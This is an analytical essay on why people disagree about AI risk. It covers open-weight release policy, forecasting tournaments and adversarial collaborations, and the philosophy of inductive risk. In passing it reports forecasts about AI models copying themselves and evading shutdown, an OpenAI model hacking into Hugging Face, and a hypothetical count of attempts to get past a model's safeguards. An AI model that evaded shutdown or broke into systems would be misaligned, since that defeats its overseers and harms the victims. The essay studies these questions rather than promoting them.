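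Governments have not settled on a policy for open weights. According to Longterm Wiki's *Open Source AI Safety*, a US government report in July 2024 recommended monitoring open weights without restricting them. More than two years later, Hedlin (2026) complained in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that what Washington should do about them was getting surprisingly little attention. AISI describes the task as balancing real benefits against security. Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that President Xi Jinping endorsed openness in a July 2026 speech and also called for "security and controllability", without saying which should take priority when they conflict. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares the European Union, the United States, China and Britain and finds no commonly adopted safety standards. Most of these official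 statements contain no accusations, so removing moral language is evidently not enough to produce agreement.

### Who has changed position, and why

OpenAI made the best-known change. In early 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek impressed the industry with an open model, Sam Altman was asked about releasing weights. He replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", but that not all his colleagues agreed (recorded by Willison). OpenAI released gpt-oss that August. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the company saw open models as "complementary to the other products that we release" (Fortune, 2025).

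Altman gave a moral reason and Brockman a commercial one, and neither mentioned new evidence about misuse. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that competition from DeepSeek mattered. Moral language did not prevent the change in this case and may even have helped, since describing the change as joining the right side of history is more flattering than describing it as copying a rival.

OpenAI's later conduct is harder to classify. It signed the July 2026 letter, but in August OpenAI's Greg Brockman warned that the next major open release, evidently GLM-5.3, would probably speed up threats significantly, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organizations to register before using their models that are best at hacking. OpenAI, which signed the letter,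 and Anthropic, which refused, therefore treat their own most dangerous models in much the same way.

Z.ai changed its practice because of what it measured. Its description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told the reporters Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds. The concession was small, and Z.ai still published the weights, but it agreed with its critics that the model was unusually good at hacking and acted on that. Moonshot AI went further in October, when it weakened its own new model shortly after Anthropic criticized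 GLM-5.3, though nothing shows that the criticism influenced Moonshot.

Alexander gives the clearest example of someone changing position because a factual assumption proved wrong. He was among those who objected to OpenAI's 2016 plan to make its work open. He assumed that advanced AI would consist of algorithms anyone could copy, so that everyone who had a model could also run their own leading laboratory. Training turned out to take enormous computing power, so people who download a model can use it but can't easily build a better one. He is now neutral on whether such work should be open.

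His neutrality is also tactical. He still doubts that open weights can last, and expects governments to ban them after the first serious disaster. But he thinks fighting supporters now would use up goodwill and fail, because they are "totally convinced of the righteousness of their cause". If he is right about them, their moral conviction made an opponent stop opposing them without bringing his estimate of the danger any closer to theirs.

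Commercial interest could also explain almost everyone's position. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) argues that self-interest on all sides hides the real difficulties. Nvidia sells chips to everyone who trains or runs a model, Hugging Face earns money from sharing models, and academics like Artzi need open models for their research. Artzi also discloses that he works for Google DeepMind. He attributes OpenAI's and Anthropic's opposition to their dependence on closed models. However, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google had just signed the letter, although both depend on closed models too. Their signatures could be public relations, which is how Artzi explains some of the others, but a theory of motives that fits both signing and refusing doesn't predict much.

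National competition is another reason people may support open models. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, and the letter presents openness as a way for the United States to lead. Hedlin wants the American government to promote safer open models so that China doesn't dominate the use of open models around the world. Someone can accept that argument without changing her estimate of the danger, because she may think that dangerous open models will exist anyway and prefer that they be American.

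### Whose power, whose risk

Even with better measurements, people would still disagree about who should hold power. Kapoor and colleagues favor open weights partly because they let more people decide what a model may do, whereas the developer of a closed model decides for everyone. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies. Amodei also fears concentrated power, but he worries most about an authoritarian government having the strongest models, and he says that whether the weights are open is irrelevant to that danger. Evidence can show who controls which models, but not whether a citizen should fear a company or a foreign state more.

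The other disagreement is about who bears the risk. A small company can save money by downloading a free model, but criminals can use the same model to attack a hospital that never agreed to that risk. Alexander is willing to wait for a first disaster, which he thinks might mean billions of dollars in hacking damage or a few deaths from anthrax, and he admits that this sounds callous. Even if his forecast is exactly right, a possible victim could object that he has no right to accept the risk for her. How much added risk is acceptable depends on the stakes as well as the odds, and the people with the most at stake may not be the ones deciding.

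Responsibility after an attack is just as unsettled. Artzi notes that when an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face in 2026, the victim had a company to turn to. If a stranger modifies a downloaded model and uses it to break into a hospital, the hospital may never find that person, and the *International AI Safety Report* says it is unclear who should answer for such harm. Suppose everyone agreed that a release would save small businesses three billion dollars and cost hacking victims one billion. Unless somebody compensated the victims, they would be paying for other people's savings, even though a supporter could call the release a clear gain for society.

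## Do shared forecasts and tests reduce disagreement about AI risk?

Nobody can test whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 the way they can test an open-weight model's hacking ability. But people who disagree can state their beliefs as probabilities, explain their reasons, and name events that would change their minds. This might reduce disagreement, because Koçak and colleagues' podcast study traced most of the dispute over extinction to forecasts and causal claims. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict the future, has tried this approach twice.

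### Two attempts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, brought together specialists in threats such as AI and nuclear war and "superforecasters", generalists with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Participants estimated the probability of various threats to humanity and had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

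In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, said that people who debate policy on these risks assume the risks are large enough to matter but rarely say what estimate they are starting from. One purpose of the tournament was to put those estimates on record, which it can do even if it changes nobody's mind.

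Some readers thought the tournament hadn't given persuasion a fair chance. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough. Others complained that people had stopped engaging with each other, or that few of the experts there knew much about machine learning.

The institute therefore organized an adversarial collaboration on AI alone in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it in full, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025. The team recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI extinction a chance below 1% in the tournament, and 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%.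 Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the study, recommended many of the concerned participants.

The collaboration lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. In these calls they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk, and most questioned experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Moderators stepped in a few times when an exchange became combative.

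At the start and end of the study, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than a trillion dollars a year. The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants.

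The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but little of this came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously, as OpenAI's GPT-4 was attracting attention that spring. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not be catastrophic, and the last gave no reason. Of the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, and their average fell slightly even though their median rose.

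The strict definition of catastrophe doesn't explain the gap either. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median concerned participant gave a 32% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

### Understanding without agreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the two groups had not engaged with each other's arguments or had failed to understand them.

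At the end of the study, all participants were asked for the best arguments on each side, to test whether they understood each other's views. Sceptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. Concerned participants gave nearly the same list when summarizing the sceptics' case. Sceptics correctly reported that the concerned group considered AI hard to control, progress fast, and companies under pressure to be careless.

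The match wasn't perfect. A reader of the institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics had missed the first argument on the concerned group's list, which was that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. The missed argument matters because it mirrors the sceptics' main one. Each side treats the outcome it expects as the default and asks the other to justify a long chain of steps.

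Some participants also said that the other group still misunderstood them, and the researchers say a deeper understanding might take longer. They still consider the summaries moderate evidence against this explanation. The study also counts against Field's suggestion that sceptics are mostly unfamiliar with safety research. These sceptics spent weeks on the subject and could explain the case for concern, yet their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

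### How to score a crux

The groups might also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, events by 2030 might reduce their disagreement. Participants and researchers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. They collected quick forecasts on 33 of these questions and more careful ones on four.

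For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers could then work out the third number, the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen, because a consistent set of beliefs has to satisfy this equation:

P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if no event)

Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happened, she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%. If it did not, she would have to lower that estimate to about 15.7%, since 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 is about 20.

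The researchers gave each question two scores. One, "value of information", measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer. A question scores well if the event is reasonably likely and would change the person's estimate a lot. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, but this question scored poorly because the sceptics thought such incidents extremely unlikely.

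"Value of discrimination" measures how much closer two people should expect their views to be once they know the answer to a question. One of the highest-scoring questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The researchers calculated the score for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The table shows the pair with the median score, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

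| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | about 30 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | about 19 points |
| Chance that testers find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

The researchers combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance that testers would find the abilities, then used that figure to predict the future gap. Averaging the two possible gaps, weighted by their probabilities, would give about 21.7 points, one point less than now. The researchers instead used a logarithmic scale, on which a change from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than a change from 15% to 18%. On that scale, the expected reduction was 5.35%, or about 1.2 of the 22.7 points.

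Blake hardly changes his mind whether or not testers find the abilities. He and Yael would move closer together only if the testers found nothing, which would reassure Yael. If the testers did find the abilities, the two would be further apart than before.

The low score is partly a result of arithmetic. If a person's beliefs are consistent, her current estimate is the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. So a sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. The institute also points out that if a single question could greatly reduce a disagreement, people would probably disagree less already. Another reason is the 70-year gap between 2030 and 2100. Participants considered one event at a time, so the study doesn't show how they would react to several surprises together.

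Trust was another obstacle. For each group, the most informative question about the period to 2030 was whether people on its own side would change their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named AI alignment researchers halved theirs. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question would not change their estimate. The question was therefore likely to increase the disagreement. Removing accusations from the debate wouldn't solve this problem, because the groups disagree about whose opinion is evidence.

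### Agreement over a thousand years

The next explanation was that the groups disagreed about the more distant future. They agreed on more than you would expect from their estimates for 2100. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned.

The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a severe fall in human well-being. The table shows each group's median estimate.

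| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At least one by 3023 | 30% | 40% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not have to add up.)

The groups gave similar totals, but the sceptics expected the danger to arrive much later. They thought AI might struggle with many remaining tasks, that robots would take longer than software, and that society might decide not to use powerful systems widely. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

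Similar total risk estimates can also hide disagreement about which disasters are likely. In forecasts for the period before 2100, for instance, the sceptics gave a 4% chance to a large fall in well-being caused by people misusing AI, and the concerned gave 2%. But the concerned gave a 12% chance to AI intentionally causing extinction, compared with the sceptics' 0.02%.

People can agree that an event would happen and still disagree about what it would mean. The researchers asked how the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year before 2070 would affect the chance of catastrophe. Ten participants thought it would mean more risk, eight thought less and four thought it would make no difference, with both groups of participants divided. Some saw such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others thought it showed that AI had become powerful enough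 to be dangerous.

The long-term results offer some basis for compromise. Many sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies, because both were "too damn high". Someone with this view could support strict safety rules alongside people whose estimates are 25 times higher, even if their estimates never converge.

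### Different starting points

The remaining explanation was that the groups see the world differently in ways that go beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned started from the history of other species, many of them large mammals, that died out when humans reached new continents, so the arrival of something more intelligent than humans looked dangerous to them. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps.

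Readers who commented on the institute's summary challenged this last point. One argued that the difference is one of worldview only if the concerned also trust such arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader thought the concerned have to rely on such arguments because they predict a break with history and need a theory to explain it, whereas sceptics can simply say that nothing like it has ever happened. A critic replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, regardless of why people make them.

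The institute has suggested studying whether the same difference appears in other debates and whether people who trust theoretical arguments make better or worse forecasts. Such a study could turn an argument about intellectual character into an empirical question.

The two groups may also have used numbers differently. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, but could be as high as four in six. Most uncertainty about AI risk comes from this kind of ignorance, so a single probability can mislead. Perhaps some sceptics reported only the risk that the evidence clearly supported, while some of the concerned included risks they couldn't rule out. That would make their estimates differ more than their beliefs do,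 though nobody has tested this explanation on the participants.

### What the study can show about moral framing

The participants discussed AI risk in mostly empirical terms for eight weeks, and their views barely converged. This counts against the idea that taking blame out of the discussion is enough to resolve the disagreement, particularly since the researchers had chosen people they expected to collaborate well.

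The study doesn't show that moral framing is harmless, because it had no comparison group that argued about the same question in moral terms. Participants who had accused each other of recklessness or fearmongering might have moved further apart, stopped talking after a week, or converged just as little. A group that only followed the news for eight weeks would also have been a useful comparison, because participants concerned about AI risk most often cited news about AI policy as their reason for changing their estimates.

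The discussion included some moral language. In the final survey, a concerned participant listed among the best arguments for worry that the leading AI companies are "reckless" and neglect simple safety measures. This accusation is also a reason to expect a catastrophe, so banning the word would have removed some of the forecast's content. The format directed moral claims towards companies that weren't taking part, and gave the participants a shared task.

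### When forecasts come due

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected 2035 to be the year an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students, while the median expert expected 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

That September, the institute checked the tournament forecasts that had come due. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both groups had greatly underestimated progress in AI, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to test results that AI systems later achieved.

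The superforecasters should not necessarily raise their estimates of extinction risk now, because the sceptics in the 2023 study had already said that progress in many AI abilities would not affect their estimates much. They doubted that powerful AI would aim to kill everyone or be able to, and an AI winning a mathematics medal doesn't address either doubt. The institute has left open how much a group's good forecasts for 2030 should increase trust in its forecasts for 2100. Checking the 2022 forecasts shows which were accurate, but not whether anyone's view of the larger risk has changed since.

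Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano also made a public bet about the olympiad. Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the training of language models from human feedback, had been arguing with Yudkowsky about whether AI would improve gradually, as Christiano expected, or in sudden jumps. In February 2022, Christiano recorded that he put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

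Yudkowsky won the bet. He had given an AI win at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so by Bayes' rule an observer should at least double the odds that Yudkowsky's view of progress is the better one. If no AI had won, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by only about 10%, because both men had expected that outcome. The bet was therefore a fair but rather weak test. It also concerned the pace of progress, and both men already regarded an AI takeover as a serious danger. Neither appears to have said publicly that the result changed his estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

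The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes far more capable than people within a few years and may then destroy them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. In November 2025, authors from both sides published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* about what they had in common.

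They agreed that AI will be at least as important as the internet, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and that AI should not control critical systems. They also supported more transparency from AI companies and more expertise in government. They still disagreed mainly about how soon AI might surpass people in general. The article contains no estimates from before and after the discussion, so it can't show whether anyone's view of the larger risk changed. It does show that people can support the same policies while disagreeing about the forecast, and that readers who had seen the two camps as opposites were partly mistaken.

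### An evening at Harvard

Views about AI risk can change quickly in other settings. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. During the roughly hour-long event, he talked for 13 minutes and then answered counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after, asking for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

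Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate rose by only about 6 points, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The size of the change depended on how much people already knew about the subject.

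| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their median estimate before it began was ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given in a 2023 survey, though the survey question didn't ask them to assume unimpeded development. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report more concern after hearing the speaker. The study had no comparison group, and the event's speaker and moderator measured its effect themselves.

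Subject to those cautions, the results are consistent with the institute's. People new to the subject may change their estimates after an hour, but people who have thought about it for years mostly don't, even after weeks of discussion. The difference has little to do with moral framing, since Soares was also making a forecast.

The event didn't produce convergence either. Before it, people with more and less knowledge of the subject gave similar estimates. Afterwards, the persuasive talk had led those with less knowledge to give higher estimates than those with more.

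### What adversarial collaborations usually achieve

Adversarial collaborations rarely end with one side conceding, so it would be a mistake to expect that of the AI study. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One scholar said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Nobody said that the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their minds enough. Isch and colleagues know of no case in which one side openly admitted complete defeat.

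The scholars were more positive about the process. Most reported little or no personal conflict, and 27 of the 29 would do it again. One found the usual exchange of published criticisms and replies much more confrontational. The method may therefore reduce hostility even where it doesn't produce convergence. But everyone who responded had finished or nearly finished a collaboration, so the survey leaves out projects that ended in a quarrel. Philip Tetlock, a co-author of the survey, also worked on both of the institute's studies and on the two collaborations described next. Much of the evidence therefore comes from people who believe in the method.

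In one of these collaborations, opponents agreed on the result but not on what it meant. Psychologists have long argued about whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals, both are equally rigid, or people at either extreme are the most rigid. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together supporters of all three views. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and rejected any that even one of them considered flawed. The only measure left was how far people revise a belief when they see evidence.

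They then asked more than 6,000 Americans to rate the accuracy of political statements before and after reading evidence for them. One statement was that the economy does better under Democratic presidents. Conservatives revised their ratings slightly less than liberals, and extremists slightly less than moderates. Each standard deviation of conservatism or extremism was associated with a revision at most about 1.5 points smaller, on a scale from −100 to 100.

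The opponents agreed that these effects were real and very small. Yet they expected both those who think conservatives are more rigid and those who think both sides are equally rigid to see the results as reasonably strong support for their own theory. The team had deliberately not decided in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter. Two researchers who agree to test whether a model evades shutdown should therefore also write down how much each possible result would change their estimates, as the institute's participants did.

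Another collaboration brought its two sides closer together. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues studied a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a group of pictures. A language model sorted the competing claims and proposed experiments, which the researchers refined and ran. The experiments showed that people overestimate the share more when the faces belong to people who are also a minority in their own community. The two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged after they saw the data. Mellers and colleagues did not compare their method with any other, so it isn't clear how much the language model or the collaboration contributed.

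In the dispute about faces, an experiment could test the disputed claim itself, which is not possible in the dispute about catastrophe. In a young field, opponents may have to settle for a less direct test. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns that when every theory has to make a prediction about the same experiment, researchers may end up testing something peripheral to the theories. The question about METR's tests may have been peripheral for Blake. He and Yael could both accept it as a fair question with a clear answer, but even the most alarming answer would have raised his estimate only from 0.20% to 0.22%.

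## When does calling a dispute empirical make it worse?

The participants in the 2023 collaboration spent eight weeks on evidence about AI risk, and their estimates hardly moved. Research can even prolong a dispute that people hope it will settle, as Sarewitz argued in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004). Sarewitz, who studies science policy, looked at fights over climate change, genetically modified crops and nuclear waste, in which the controversy grew along with the evidence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

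1. A complicated problem involves more facts than anyone can take into account. Climate change is a question about weather, farming, energy, public health and economic growth, among other things.
2. People therefore have to select facts, and what they care about affects which ones seem important. They can do this honestly.
3. Each side can usually build its case from sound research, so new research gives both of them more material.
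4. While they argue about the evidence, nobody has to state or defend the values that guided the selection.

Sarewitz calls this an "excess of objectivity". He wants people to argue about values openly, through politics, and only then decide what research would help.

One of Sarewitz's examples is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. The site's safety depends partly on how fast water seeps through the rock, because water can corrode the containers and carry radioactive material away. Early studies put the rate at 4 to 10 millimetres a year. Later ones lowered it to between 0.1 and 1, which made the site dry enough to meet safety standards, and this estimate stood for more than a decade. Then outside critics pushed the Department of Energy to dig a tunnel down to the planned depth. Water in the rock contained traces of Cold War nuclear tests, so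 it had travelled 300 metres down in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts then put the rate between 1 and 30 millimetres a year, and attempts to repeat the measurement gave inconsistent results. In 2002 the government moved ahead with the site anyway. Because the science had become less certain, Sarewitz attributes the decision to Republican control of Washington.

The example supports his claim that research may not end a dispute, but it gives weaker support to the claim that research makes one worse. The tunnel gave people good reason to doubt a convenient estimate, and anyone living near the site was better off knowing that. It is also hard to tell whether research makes disputes more bitter. *The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010) observes that after 20 years and $25 billion of government-sponsored research, the climate controversy was more bitter than ever, but it also mentions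 a failed summit and partisanship in Congress. Governments tend to pay for research on subjects people are already fighting about, and nobody knows how bitter the fight would have been without the research.

Sarewitz himself discusses the most obvious counterexample, the Montreal Protocol, in which countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Science helped there, but the conditions were favourable. Scientists had identified a single main cause, which made the problem easier than most. He adds that diplomats were open to cuts before the main scientific questions had been answered, and that the chemical company DuPont had invented substitutes.

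He also compares environmental disputes with the 2000 US presidential election, which came down to a few hundred votes in Florida. The Supreme Court stopped the recounts, and most Americans accepted George W. Bush as president without ever agreeing on who had received more votes. Sarewitz doubts that a panel of experts could have done as well, because it would have had to decide which spoiled ballots to count, and the winner depended on that choice. However, the Court's ruling was enough to make Bush president, whereas a vote to allow a dangerous AI model doesn't make it safe. A legislature may therefore settle the political dispute and still fail to prevent a disaster.

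### Tornadoes and abortion

Roger Pielke, in his book *The Honest Broker*, distinguishes disputes that information can settle from those it can't. Pannell (2007) adapts his examples in *Tornado politics and abortion politics*. As a tornado approaches, the people in a building have to choose between its basement, which is fairly safe, and a shelter some distance away, which is safer if they get there in time. They all want to survive, so a good forecast of the tornado's path should settle the matter. When a community is deciding whether to allow abortion, people want different things, and each side will probably use any new fact to support its existing position.

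Pannell thinks scientists sometimes treat the second kind of dispute as if it were the first, and gives climate change as an example. In *When Scientists Politicize Science*, Pielke (2006) recommends that scientists offer policymakers a range of options instead of claiming there is only one response. An AI researcher could follow this advice by describing what would probably happen if a company published a model's weights, sold access to the model, or waited six months.

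The contrast is useful, but Pannell presents the examples as extremes, and most disputes about AI fall between them. Even a tornado can raise a question of values if someone wants to leave the basement to fetch a neighbour. People also disagree about which kind of dispute they are having. A supporter of open weights may think her opponents have misjudged the danger, while they think she cares too little about the victims.

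### One estimate, two decisions

Some arithmetic can help tell these apart. Suppose releasing an AI system brings a benefit B and, with probability p, causes a loss L. Someone who goes by expected value will release the system if p × L is less than B, or equivalently, if p is less than B/L.

Anna and Ben both think the loss would be 50 times the benefit, so each would accept a probability of loss of up to 2%. Anna puts the probability at 1%, which makes the expected loss half the benefit, so she favours release. Ben puts it at 5%, which makes the expected loss 2.5 times the benefit, so he opposes release. After seeing new evidence, they both put it at 3%. The expected loss is then 1.5 times the benefit, so Anna now opposes release too and the dispute is over.

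Clara and David also agree on 3%, but Clara thinks the loss would be 10 times the benefit and David thinks it would be 200 times.

| | Loss | Would release if p is below | Expected loss at 3% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50B | 2% | 1.5B | Against |
| Ben | 50B | 2% | 1.5B | Against |
| Clara | 10B | 10% | 0.3B | Release |
| David | 200B | 0.5% | 6B | Against |

Calling the dispute empirical helps Anna and Ben, because it leads them to look for the evidence that will settle it, but it harms Clara and David. If Clara assumes David has the facts wrong, she will keep sending him studies that support a figure he already accepts, and when he still disagrees, she may decide he is dishonest.

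Evidence could still settle their dispute if it moved the estimate far enough, because they would both release the system below 0.5% and neither would above 10%. Pielke's contrast doesn't make clear that the same two people can be in a tornado dispute or an abortion dispute depending on what the evidence shows.

Clara and David should also ask each other what they included in the loss. If he expects a million deaths and she expects fifty thousand, they have another factual disagreement. If they expect the same deaths but weigh them differently against the benefit, they disagree about values. Some people would reject the calculation altogether because they think a company has no right to endanger people who never agreed to the risk, even if p × L is less than B.

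The dispute over extinction looks more like Anna and Ben's, at least among people who have studied it. At the end of the 2023 collaboration, the two sides' median estimates were 0.12% and 20%. With estimates that far apart, two people with identical values could easily reach opposite decisions. Settling values first, as Sarewitz recommends, would not have helped the two sides much.

### How much evidence is enough?

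So far we have treated p as a number that researchers simply find. In practice they have to decide when the evidence is good enough to report a result, and they may be wrong. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this risk brings ethics into science itself. No hypothesis is ever completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We need stronger evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

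Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. They should report probabilities and let other people decide. Suppose a scientist has tested a batch of polio vaccine for live virus, and a doctor wants to give it to a child while a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The probability that the batch is free of live virus may be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child. If so, whether the scientist declares the vaccine safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. If she reports the probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each make the right choice.

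Rudner had anticipated this objection. He said that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct, which still requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that the problem was serious and might be fatal to his view. He also admitted that physics textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them.

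Clara and David's case shows why Jeffrey's proposal is attractive. They can both take the same researcher's 3% estimate, multiply it by their own estimates of the loss, and see where they differ. If she had told them only that the system was "safe" or "unsafe", her answer would have depended on how much risk she considered acceptable, and they would not have known how much that was.

The philosopher Heather Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that values enter before scientists have any probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, to find out whether it caused cancer. Pathologists have examined the same slides of rat liver at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. The paper industry requested the third count, in 1990. The seven pathologists who did it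 disagreed so often that they settled the classifications by majority vote.

A pathologist who counts every doubtful case as cancer will make dioxin look more dangerous than it may be, which can lead to needless regulation, while one who counts none may leave the public exposed. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, but livers exposed to higher doses also showed other damage, so an expert could recognize the high-dose slides. Douglas concludes that the pathologists had to consider which mistake would be worse. Later choices included whether to assume that dioxin is harmless below some dose. Countries that assumed this allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as those that did not.

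Something similar could easily happen in AI research. Suppose a laboratory tries 1,000 times to get past a model's safeguards. It succeeds outright in 10 attempts, and in another 40 the model gives an answer that might be useful to a criminal. The safeguards' failure rate is 1% or 5%, depending on how the laboratory classifies the doubtful answers. If Anna and Ben had used this test, they could have got their different estimates from the same transcripts.

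The laboratory can report both figures and publish the doubtful answers, much as Jeffrey would want. This is good practice, but it doesn't always help the person making the decision. Anna and Ben would release the system only if the probability were below 2%, so they can't decide based on "between 1% and 5%". Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

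Douglas says that wanting something to be true is still a bad reason to believe it. Values affect how much evidence a scientist asks for, but they matter very little once the chance of error is tiny.

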